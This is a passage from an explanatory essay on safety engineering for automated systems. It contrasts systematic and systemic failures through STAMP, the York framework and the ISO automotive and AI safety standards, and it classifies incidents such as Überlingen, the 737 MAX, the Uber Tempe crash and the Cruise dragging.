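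Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that covers accidents with and without failures. In STAMP, safety depends on enforcing constraints on how a system behaves, and an accident happens when the controls that should enforce them are inadequate. One constraint for the truck is that it must always be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover. Either a worn brake valve or a water cart could lead the truck to violate that constraint.

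Control works through a loop. The controller may be software, a person or a whole management team. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process's current state and a way to observe that state. On the truck, the driving software compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance in its model and commands the brakes. The brakes slow the truck, the sensors measure its new speed and position, and the software updates its model. Any link in this loop can go wrong even when none of the equipment is faulty.

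| Link in the loop | On the truck | How it can go wrong with nothing broken |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's rules | Software that sets the speed and commands the brakes | The rules allow 40 km/h in all weather |
| Model of the process | Stored values for load, position and available braking | The stored braking value is for a dry road |
| Control action | The brake command | The command comes too late, or ends before the truck has stopped |
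| Brakes and road | Brakes, tyres and road surface | The brakes apply their full force, but the wet surface gives too little grip |
| Feedback | Measurements of speed, position and obstacles | No sensor measures grip, so the stored value stays the same |
| Other controllers | The water-cart crew and the control room | The crew wets the road without telling the people who set truck speeds |

According to *Engineering a Safer World*, accidents most often result from a mismatch between a controller's model and the real state of the process. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 touched down in bad weather, but its control logic still classified it as flying and held back the ground-braking systems for about ten seconds. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) cites this as a typical case. People's mental models can be wrong in the same way. The operators at Moerdijk had no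 display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat.

Delays can cause an accident even when the controller issues the right command. The truck's one-second reaction time includes the interval between sensor readings, the computing time and the time the brakes take to build up pressure. If the reaction time were cut to half a second, the truck would still need about 47 metres to stop on the wet road, so it would hit the vehicle, though more slowly.

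The driving software also has controllers above it. The supplier sets its parameters, the mine's managers approve the traffic rules, and a regulator oversees the mine. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback to know whether those constraints are working. The water cart's supervisor may have a dust target and receive daily dust reports, but get no information about stopping distances. If nobody is responsible for keeping the stopping distance shorter than the sensor range, a STAMP analyst would count that as a cause of the collision, alongside the wet surface.

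Controls that were once adequate can also become inadequate. *Engineering a Safer World* uses Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without the necessary changes in others. At Moerdijk, scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed. A mine makes the same kind of mistake if it doubles its watering in a dry summer without changing truck speeds.

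Leplat also studied places where two controllers act on the same process. He cited a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where activities overlapped, although these areas were only a small part of the total. The haul road is such an area because the truck's software and the water-cart crew both affect the truck's stopping distance.

STAMP's breadth is also a weakness. Once an accident has happened, an analyst can describe almost any cause as inadequate control, so the theory is hard to refute. It also gives no probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, and she suspects that attempts to extend probability calculations to software and management will not succeed. However, a mine with a limited budget has to decide whether to deal with wet roads or worn valves first. STAMP can show that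 both need attention, but to rank them the mine needs other evidence, such as how often trucks meet obstacles on wet roads.

### The York framework

The *Safer Complex Systems* framework, which McDermid and colleagues developed at the University of York, divides a system into three layers. The governance layer consists of laws, standards and regulators. The management layer covers the organisations that design, run and maintain the system, and the task and technical layer covers the machines and the people who work with them. Some failures come from interactions between layers, and nobody could predict or control them by looking at one layer alone.

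The framework describes a chain from the causes of complexity, through its consequences, to systemic failure. On the wet road, the causes include a surface that changes from hour to hour and equipment from several organisations. One consequence is a "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what they manage to specify. The mine wants trucks that never hit anything, but its specifications cover a detection range and a braking force. The resulting systemic failure is a "model mismatch", in which the driver of the water cart knows that the road is wet but the truck's software has no value for it.

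McDermid and colleagues distinguish design-time controls, such as hazard analysis, simulation and redundancy, from operation-time controls, such as monitoring, rehearsing for emergencies and managing change. For example, engineers could have simulated the truck on a wet surface before delivery, and the mine could lower the speed limit automatically wherever the water cart has just been. They give operation-time controls more weight in complex systems than in traditional ones, because some behaviour appears only in use. Operation-time controls are the only option for systems that nobody designed as a whole, and a haul road shared by trucks, water carts and contractors' vehicles comes close to being such a system.

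The framework also distinguishes robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. A lower speed limit for wet roads makes the mine more robust. A truck that slows down whenever its brakes achieve less than expected, whatever the reason, is also somewhat resilient, because it would cope with spilled oil or loose gravel even if nobody had foreseen them.

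Britain's smart motorways, which open the emergency lane to traffic, show how a change can undermine controls that worked. The trial had emergency refuges every 500 metres and a reduced speed limit in that lane, and injury accidents fell by half. In the wider network, the authorities allowed refuges every 1.6 kilometres and the usual limit of 70 miles per hour, and they inconsistently installed equipment to detect stopped vehicles. Accidents on those stretches increased significantly. McDermid and colleagues had limited information and present their explanation as a hypothesis, but the trial's safety evidence no longer applied to the wider network.

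Their definition of systemic failure is much narrower than the one in ISO/TR 12489, under which even a worn valve can lead to a systemic failure. They exclude failures due to faulty components, buggy software, poor manufacture or wear, although any of these can trigger a systemic failure. For example, they do not count it as systemic when poor engineering or manufacturing causes a brake to seize and a tyre to burst on landing. They consider the Boeing 737 MAX accidents systemic because the unsafe behaviour emerged from the whole system, including the pilots.

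The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the airflow gave a wrong reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts. The wrong reading triggered the crashes but was not their only cause. McDermid and colleagues call the situation an "authority mismatch" because the pilots were responsible for the aircraft but had limited power to override the software.

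The other layers contributed too. Boeing had told regulators, according to Kroll and colleagues, that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft to keep flying, which McDermid and colleagues see as a possible failure of governance.

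The MAX case differs less from the burst tyre than it first appears. Letting a single sensor trigger MCAS was also poor engineering, and McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation with pilots responding to failures might have revealed the danger. The MAX is therefore a good example of a system-level accident, but not of one in which every part worked.

### Two safeguards in conflict at Überlingen

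The mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, is closer to an accident without failures. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 from Bergamo to Brussels and a Tupolev Tu-154 from Moscow to Barcelona were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. To keep them apart, an air traffic controller in Zurich monitored their positions, and each aircraft carried a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend.

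The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. A few seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

In STAMP's terms, two controllers acted on the same aircraft without coordination. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the ground controller. The Tupolev's crew did not tell the controller about TCAS's command to climb, so the controller had no reason to doubt that the descent would separate the aircraft.

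Elliott (2016), in *Why major accidents are not due to random failures*, an article for the assurance company DNV, calls this a "no-failure accident" and says that adding a second safeguard had made flying less safe. That is true when the two safeguards conflict, although TCAS may well prevent more collisions than it causes. A redundancy calculation like the one for the truck's two brake channels covers only cases where neither safeguard acts. It leaves out cases where both act and contradict each other, and how often these occur depends on the procedures, however reliable the equipment is.

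"No-failure" is accurate for the equipment in the Überlingen collision but doubtful for the people. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), gave two immediate causes: the controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were getting too close, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS command. It also listed systemic causes, including that the air navigation company had for years tolerated having only one controller at work during quiet periods at night while the other rested. Only the Boeing's crew escaped criticism, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

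It is unclear whether the Tupolev's crew "failed", because nobody had settled what the rules required of them. The BFU, which FlightGlobal quotes, considered that the only response TCAS allows to a command is to follow it, but it also found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an analysis on a website for pilots, adds that American regulations clearly required pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, while the international ones did not cover the question. Whether or not the crew failed, the solution, as Elliott argues, was to design the conflict out, as the aviation industry has since done, rather than to estimate its probability.

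### Whether "emergent" only means "not analysed in time"

The conflict between TCAS and controllers was known before 2002. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people came within 35 feet of each other, according to Albright, after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Shell had similar incidents with the changed catalyst at other plants before the explosion at Moerdijk. Anybody who knew how the truck braked on a wet surface could have predicted the collision on the haul road with simple arithmetic. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that people call a failure "emergent" when nobody analysed it in time, or when somebody knew about it and ignored it.

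Kroll and colleagues support the second half of that charge. They call it a misconception that major disasters result from inherently unforeseeable interactions, because close examination shows that people knew the hazards and that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Carhart and colleagues point out that if an emergent event is one that people did not expect, the same event can be emergent to one observer and obvious to another. Some theorists object that a scientific phenomenon cannot depend on what an observer knows.

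One reply is to drop unpredictability from the definition. DNV's essay *Reductionism vs Systems approach* argues that engineers can model interactions and predict unsafe behaviour from them, and that a system can be unsafe even when each part meets its own specification. In this sense the collision on the wet road is emergent because no description of the truck or the water cart alone contains it, even though somebody could have calculated it. This reply is sound, but it conflicts with the York framework, which defines complex behaviour as unpredictable even from knowledge of the parts and their interactions. By that definition the wet road collision would not count as complex behaviour, and perhaps the 737 MAX would not either.

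A second reply is that hindsight makes the analysis look easier than it was. Suppose ten conditions matter at a mine, such as load, slope, dust and road surface, and each has four possible states. That gives more than a million combinations, but investigators need to examine only the one that led to the accident. However, the wet-road collision depends only on speed, detection range and surface. There are 7,680 ways to set any three of the ten conditions, few enough to run through a simulator, so the sceptic is right that the mine could have found this one. Such a search covers only the conditions on the list, though. At Moerdijk everybody believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, so the reaction would not have been on anyone's list.

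Some interactions don't exist until the machine is in use. After a few months, the drivers of other vehicles at the mine may learn that the driverless trucks always stop for them and begin to pull out closer in front. No analysis before delivery could have measured that habit, because it is a response to the trucks. Carhart and colleagues use the term strong emergence for cases like this, where the behaviour of the whole changes the behaviour of its parts, so studying the parts in isolation cannot reveal the effect. They write that in its strongest form, some events would be unpredictable whatever people knew about the parts and their rules, but none of the accidents described here requires that form to explain it.

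STAMP gets around the problem because a constraint can cover combinations that nobody has listed. A rule that the truck must always be able to stop within its sensor range applies to water, mud, oil and a steep descent. The rule is hard to enforce because the truck needs an estimate of the grip ahead before it has to brake. On a watered road, the mine could supply that estimate by sending the water cart's position to the trucks.

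## Whether the two kinds can be separated, and where machine learning fits

The collision on the watered road looks both systemic and systematic. It is systemic because nobody could have found the problem by examining the truck or the water cart alone. It also repeats, as a systematic failure does, because any truck at 40 km/h that comes upon a parked vehicle on a freshly watered road will stop too late.

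"Systematic" describes a failure by its origin and the fact that it repeats, while "systemic" describes it by the level at which it appears. A failure can therefore be both, only one or neither, as four cases from the mine show.

| | One part, examined alone, shows the problem | The problem appears only when parts, people and surroundings interact |
|---|---|---|
| A cause in the lifecycle makes the failure repeat | Systematic only: the software's speed limit comes from the truck's empty mass | Both: a truck with no defective part cannot stop on a watered road |
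| No such cause makes it repeat | Neither: a brake valve wears out | Systemic only: a truck stops just past a bend after a random sensor failure, and a contractor behind it pulls out into the path of another truck |

The classification of the contractor's collision is the most debatable of the four. Stopping was the correct response to the failed sensor. Repeating the sensor failure would not reliably repeat the collision, because the outcome depended on timing and on one driver's choice. The next truck with a failed sensor might stop on a straight road with nobody behind it. A critic could argue that the mine needed a rule about where trucks may stop, which would put the case in the same cell as the watered road.

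The column also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. McDermid and colleagues point out that an automated vehicle can be a system of electronic components or, if the subject is a transport service, one part of a system that includes other traffic and the city's infrastructure. If a truck's brake controller misreads a healthy sensor because the two use different units, the truck's supplier would see an interaction between parts, while the mine's operator would see a defective truck. The row stays the same because the lifecycle cause does not depend on the boundary.

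### What each reading would put in a hazard log

Engineers who accept the table can still disagree about what belongs in its right-hand column. The disagreement appears in the hazard log, which is the running record of a system's known hazards, their causes and the controls on them.

ISO/TR 12489 gives the broad reading, which the IADC Lexicon reproduces. Under this reading, even the worn brake valve's failure is systemic. It also covers spurious failures. If a parking brake needs pressure to stay released, a valve that will not pass pressure causes an unnecessary stop, and that effect also depends on the valve's place in the system.

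The York reading of systemic failure is the narrow one, and it excludes wear, poor engineering and buggy software except as triggers. Traditional safety engineers sort failures of a function into omission, commission and incorrect operation. McDermid and colleagues knew of no equivalent list for systemic failures, so they proposed their own categories. Besides the model and authority mismatches, these include the decision mismatch, in which a decision suits the available data but is unsafe given the full context. For example, a control room might send a truck up a ramp that the map shows as open, after a grader has started work there.

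| Event | Entry on the broad reading | Entry on the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Brake valve wears out | Systemic, because the danger comes from the valve's place in the braking system | Component failure, and a possible trigger |
| Speed limit uses the empty mass | Systemic, by the same reasoning | Engineering error, and a possible trigger |
| Truck cannot stop on a watered road | Systemic by definition, but a list of component failure modes would not lead anyone to it | Systemic: the truck's software has no value for the wet surface |

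On the broad reading, almost every dangerous entry is systemic, so the label does not help anyone decide what to do. The narrow reading picks out the hazards that need an analysis of interactions, but a mine that recorded only those would have no entry for its worn valves, so it would also need an ordinary list of component failures. Two of the York authors, Burton and McDermid, later offered a definition that is easier to apply. *Closing the gaps* (2023) defines a systemic failure as one at system level caused by interactions between the components' behaviours, or by interactions with or dependence on the environment. The failure does not have to be unpredictable. The paper also extends the definition to management and regulation, so a regulator's poor decision to allow a system into service can count.

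A mine can avoid much of the argument by recording where in the lifecycle each hazard's cause arose and whose equipment or actions combine to produce the hazard, instead of choosing one label.

### Whether a systemic failure is only a missing requirement

A sceptic can argue that systemic failure needs no separate name. The truck's specification was defective because it did not define how the truck must behave on a wet surface. The failure follows whenever the triggering conditions occur, and only a change to the design or operating procedures removes it, so it meets the IEC 61508-4 definition of systematic failure. The same argument covers the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was not required to ignore its leg sensors high above the surface, and arguably Überlingen, where the international rules did not settle whom a crew should obey. On this view, every systemic failure is a systematic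 failure of specification, and the remedy is to write better specifications.

The usual reply is that no development process can list all the interactions in an open environment, one whose contents the developers do not control. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers and engineers from the vehicle, chip and rail industries, argues that developers cannot foresee every situation a driving system will meet, and that they can reduce the resulting uncertainty but never eliminate it.

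Learning from experience reduces risk slowly when the risk is spread across many rare causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine has 500 rare combinations of conditions, each of which causes a near miss about once in 50 years. Together they cause about ten near misses a year, so a year of trials would reveal about ten of the 500. If the mine then fixed those ten perfectly, the other 490 would still cause about 9.8 near misses a year. Trials work well when a few common causes account for most of the risk.

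The sceptic is still right that systemic failures are usually systematic too, apart from cases like the contractor's collision, which may not repeat. The definition in IEC 61508-4 requires a deterministic link to a cause, but not that anyone could have foreseen it, so a specification can be defective even if nobody could have written a complete one. However, the reply does undermine the proposed remedy, because "write better specifications" assumes that somebody has a complete list to check them against.

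In practice, the two kinds still differ in who has to look for the problem and for how long. The supplier could have found the wrong speed limit from its own data on the truck, corrected it once and closed the entry in the log. Finding the watered-road problem takes both the supplier's braking data and the mine's watering schedule, and the entry has to stay open because the schedule may change next summer. The mine can conclude from the term "systematic" that a spare part will not fix that failure, and from "systemic" whom to invite to the analysis and that the work continues after commissioning.

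### The semantic gap

Specifications were incomplete even before vehicles drove themselves, but human drivers made up for much of what was missing. A mine operator can tell a driver to take a load to the crusher without mentioning wet roads, because the driver will see the water and slow down. A supplier who removes the driver has to specify that behaviour or accept that the truck lacks it.

Behaviour that the supplier leaves out falls into the semantic gap, which the York framework lists among the consequences of complexity. In the definition Burton and McDermid adopt, the gap exists when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the system's explicit specification. For example, the intention that trucks never hit anything covers parked vehicles, people and fallen rocks. It may also cover a plastic sheet blowing across the road, although an emergency stop for one could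 itself be dangerous. A specification that gives only a detection range and a braking force leaves most of these cases undecided.

Burton and McDermid give three causes. The environment is complex and unpredictable, as when the road surface changes from hour to hour. The system and its interactions with people and other machines are also complex. Finally, people transfer decisions to a machine that lacks their understanding of the context. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), an article by safety researchers in the magazine *Computer*, includes the problem in its description of autonomy, saying that autonomous systems pursue objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. Its example is a drive from York to London, during which a person fills in the necessary details along the way.

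The semantic gap explains why the sceptic's missing requirements become more common with autonomy. Burton and McDermid also link it to gaps in liability and moral responsibility, because it is unclear who answers for a truck that does something nobody intended and nobody ruled out. The idea provides no way to measure the gap, so two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the same haul truck's specification is nearly complete.

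### Where the errors of a trained model belong

Machine learning offers a way round the specification problem. Engineers collect labelled images and adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its answers match the labels, instead of writing rules for recognising a vehicle. Suppose a driverless truck uses such a network to find obstacles, and most of the training images showed clean vehicles. One evening the truck approaches a parked pickup covered in road-coloured dust, with the sun low behind it, and the network does not report a vehicle. The camera and processor work, and the code carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, so a line-by-line code review would find no mistake.

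This miss is a systematic failure. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a model that stops learning before it enters service is deterministic, so it always gives the same response to an identical input, whether that response is right or wrong. Every truck with the same network would miss the pickup in that light, so the failure is the same kind as the wrong speed limit, not the worn valve.

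Some familiar safeguards are weaker than they look when failures repeat under the same conditions. Pai's example is an aircraft braking system that searches for No Entry signs in sets of 12 successive images. Suppose its network misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all 12 images would be one in a trillion. But if the misses occur because one sign in ten is too faded for the network to recognise, the network will miss that sign in all 12 images, so the chance is still 10%.

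Like the software with the wrong speed limit, a deterministic model can still have a failure probability, which depends on the inputs it meets. Pai defines this as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x for which the response is incorrect.

A mine whose main ramp faces the setting sun would have a higher figure than one whose ramp does not.

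Engineers disagree about what to do with this probability. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose counting the model's errors toward the safety function's limit on dangerous random failures. Suppose stopping for obstacles must meet SIL 2, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and hardware failures account for 4 × 10⁻⁷. The model may then cause at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the truck meets one obstacle an hour, the model may miss at most six in ten million. A model that finds 99.9% of obstacles misses about 1,700 times as many as allowed.

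*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes the opposing view that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design problems behind the failures. That is a fair criticism of anyone who only measures the failure rate, since a miss rate of one in a thousand does not show that dust and low sun are responsible. But leaving the errors out of the calculation treats them as zero, which is worse. An engineer can count every miss against the allowance and still investigate each one for a pattern.

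One way to decide whether the miss is also systemic is to imagine that the truck had a perfect detector. The collision with the dusty pickup would not happen, so its cause lies mainly in one part. The collision on the watered road would still happen, because there the truck detected the vehicle at its specified range. Nolte and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty specific to AI from uncertainty that comes from operating in an open world, which also affects conventional software. The pickup case would be more systemic if the mine had stopped washing its pickups to save water without telling anyone who knew what the network had been trained on.

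### Functional insufficiency in ISO 21448

The car industry has a separate standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO 26262, its functional safety standard, covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, and it assumes that the function is safe if it works as intended. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), does not make that assumption. It formally applies to series-production road vehicles, so a mine that used it would be borrowing its concepts.

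The central concept is functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete following-distance specification lets the car get too close to the one ahead. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range. Either can stay dormant until a specific condition of a driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it.

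The dusty pickup illustrates the steps the standard sets out from there to harm. The dust and the low sun are the triggering condition. They activate a performance insufficiency in the network, which produces an output insufficiency, in this case a list of obstacles that omits the pickup. If the truck relies on the camera alone, it drives on, which is hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls the insufficiency single-point. If the truck also has a laser scanner covering the road, it drives on only when something such as airborne dust stops the scanner from detecting the pickup as well, which makes the insufficiency multiple-point. Harm follows if someone is in the pickup and cannot get away in time.

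On the watered road, the 40 km/h limit is an insufficiency of specification, much like the cruise control's following distance. The limit based on the empty mass probably is one too, because the software works as specified. Under IEC 61508, that would be a systematic failure, so the boundary between the two car standards does not match the boundary between systematic and systemic. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because different measures address them, such as restricting where a function may operate or searching for unknown triggering conditions in long road tests. This reason is practical, like the difference that remains after the sceptic's argument.

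ISO 21448 leaves the problem of unlisted conditions unsolved. Developers look for triggering conditions, deal with those they find, and then argue that hazardous encounters with the rest are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for the remaining risk. One of its example validation targets is an endurance run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour, with no value given for Y. They add that the standard concentrates on technical limitations and does not address a system's resilience to conditions nobody has found.

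### Standards written for AI

ISO extended this approach to machine learning in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification, which is less established than a full international standard. It applies the existing division to an AI system's errors, with malfunctions covered by an extended version of ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies by an extended version of ISO 21448. The network's failure to detect the dusty pickup is a functional insufficiency, while a memory fault that corrupted its stored numbers would be a malfunction. The document adds a model of how AI errors arise, for deriving safety requirements, but it gives no detailed list of what a safe AI system must do because, according to ISO, the applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Developers instead build a safety argument for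 each project.

ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a weakness in this approach, which assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, there is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Nolte and colleagues likewise call for more work to connect the vehicle and component levels. A developer could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still build a network to the wrong error rates.

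Outside the car industry, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. A British catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists Part 1 as begun in February 2025, and BSI, the British standards body, says the scope has not changed from the original deliverable. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A truck supplier in late 2026 therefore has guidance from TR 5469 and drafts of its successor.

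TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), keeps the IEC 61508 definition of systematic failure and explains why the usual defences against it work poorly for trained models. In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the written specification, so a reviewer has no individual statements to check. The semantic gap remains, now in the collection of images and the rules for labelling them. Fixes are also less certain. If engineers add pictures of dusty pickups and retrain the network, its response to something else may change, such as a person standing beside a wheel. Correcting the wrong speed limit carries much less risk of this kind, because an engineer can see what else uses that number.

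The report sorts AI into classes by how far existing methods can assure it, and into usage levels by what it does in the system. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known at publication. Deep neural networks are likely to be Class II or III. Usage levels run from A1, where AI can make the safety function's decisions automatically, to D, where the AI has no effect on a safety function. A network that alone decides whether the truck brakes for an obstacle is at level A1. If it is also Class III, the report gives no set of requirements for it.

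An engineer can instead keep the network for ordinary driving and add a conventional safety function, such as a radar that brakes for any solid object ahead. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, such a supervisory function is not always feasible, for instance when the decisions are highly complex. On the haul road, the radar would probably detect the dusty pickup. But on the watered road, a radar with the same 45-metre range would brake no earlier than the network did, and the truck would still hit the parked vehicle.

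## Five incidents with autonomous machines, classified

Real incidents are harder to classify than the invented haul-truck cases, because several things usually went wrong and people disagree about which mattered most. Four questions make the incidents comparable: whether a part departed from its specification, whether the same conditions would reproduce the event, at which step of the lifecycle the cause entered, and what remedy followed. The remedy shows what people thought the cause was, though later events can show that they were wrong or only partly right.

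### Two haul trucks that drove off during recovery

At a mine in Western Australia, a trailer that provided wireless coverage for two driverless haul trucks failed. The trucks stopped, as the protocol for lost communications required, and the mine sent two operators to recover them by hand. The operators were about to board when the trucks drove forward. WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator, describes the incident in its report *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations*.

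Staff wrongly believed that all the driverless trucks in the area had lost contact and could not restart on their own, so they gave instructions to deactivate them. The two trucks still had contact. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost it, and the haulage system keeps trucks out of a "safety bubble" that it projects around such vehicles. When somebody deactivated the last of these vehicles, the bubble disappeared and the two trucks resumed their last command. They gave two blasts of the horn and moved off. One operator climbed into a cab and took control, while the other got clear as the second truck drove past.

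The communications trailer did not meet its specification, but the trucks responded safely to its failure by stopping. The danger came afterwards, from functions that apparently worked as their designers intended. The trucks were in "exception mode", a hold that ended when its cause cleared. They were unsafe to approach because they were not suspended. Indicator lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them.

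Anyone who repeated the steps would cause the same restart, but this would endanger only people near the trucks at that moment. The near miss had causes in the design, which let staff override a critical safety control, and in operation, where people did not understand what the trucks would do in each mode. It belongs in the cell for both in the two-by-two table of systematic and systemic failures.

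A mine that logged this as a hardware failure would buy a second trailer. Trucks would then stop less often, and the trailer would help with limited network redundancy, which WorkSafe WA lists among the contributory causes. But the same hazard would remain whenever a nearby vehicle lost contact for another reason, such as a fault in its own radio. The other listed causes suggest two different remedies, suspending a truck before anyone approaches it and preventing staff from removing a safety bubble while people are on the ground nearby.

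### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. It was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h), with one person behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash, mainly from the records of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

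| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detects Herzberg, then switches between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classifies her as "other", treats her as a static object in the car's lane and slightly alters its planned path |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classifies her as a bicycle and registers an emergency, which starts a one-second delay called action suppression |
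| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends and an alarm sounds for the operator |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Whenever the classification changed, the software could no longer use the object's earlier positions to predict its path. For some objects the software could use an assumed goal instead, but Uber's engineers had not specified a goal for "other" objects or for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software therefore treated a person walking steadily into the lane as if they were standing still. The engineers had added action suppression to check for false alarms and reduce extreme braking. They had not designed the software to brake hard once a crash was imminent, because they assumed the operator would step in. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever the self-driving system was on.

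Police investigators worked out that Herzberg needed only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to get clear. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at 7 m/s² the moment the software registered the emergency, it would have reached her position about 0.8 seconds later than it did, long enough for her to get clear at normal walking pace. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act, the car would probably still have hit her, but at about 33 km/h.

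Most of the software therefore followed its design, but the switching between classifications is harder to judge. Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, criticises the NTSB for not investigating the learned classifier or asking whether its training data had gaps. Without that analysis, nobody can tell whether the classifier failed to meet Uber's requirements or the requirements were too weak.

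The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. The agency said Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

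Macrae analysed 48 reports on the crash and grouped its sources into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. He shows how decisions in one domain undermined assumptions in another. Engineers relied on the operator as the last safeguard, but managers had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in October 2017. Uber's cars had driven the test circuit about 50,000 times. Such repetition wears down operators' attention, which the company had no system for monitoring. Operators regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks and trained for it, but the software was not properly designed to handle them.

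The software would have responded the same way to another pedestrian it classified in the same sequence, so that part of the accident is systematic. The operator was not watching, and an attentive one would probably have prevented the death. The crash is also systemic, because the danger came from combining a car that would not brake in an emergency with an operator whom nobody was helping to stay alert.

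Each narrower label leads to an incomplete remedy. Treating the crash as operator error calls for a better operator, who would still do the same monotonous job in the same car. Treating it as a software defect calls for better software. Uber did revise its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The car would then have been about 70 metres away, and gentle braking at 2.2 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But at the time of the crash Uber could put new software on public roads without passing a defined set of track tests, so correcting the software for this scenario would not have kept the next fault off public roads. The NTSB therefore addressed recommendations to Arizona and the federal road safety regulator as well as to Uber.

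### The Cruise car that moved again

In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her too. Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that after stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath.

The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen reject that description because the car moved without first establishing where the person it had just struck was. The disagreement is easier to settle if the event is split in two:

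P(dragging) = P(person under the car) × P(car moves, given a person under it)

The first factor is small, and much of it is outside the developer's control, although Koopman and Widen think the robotaxi could arguably have driven more defensively. The second factor depends on the design, and may be close to 1 if the software pulls over after a collision and the sensors cannot detect a person under the car. The product of the two is small, which makes the company's description sound plausible, but the event is rare entirely because of the first factor.

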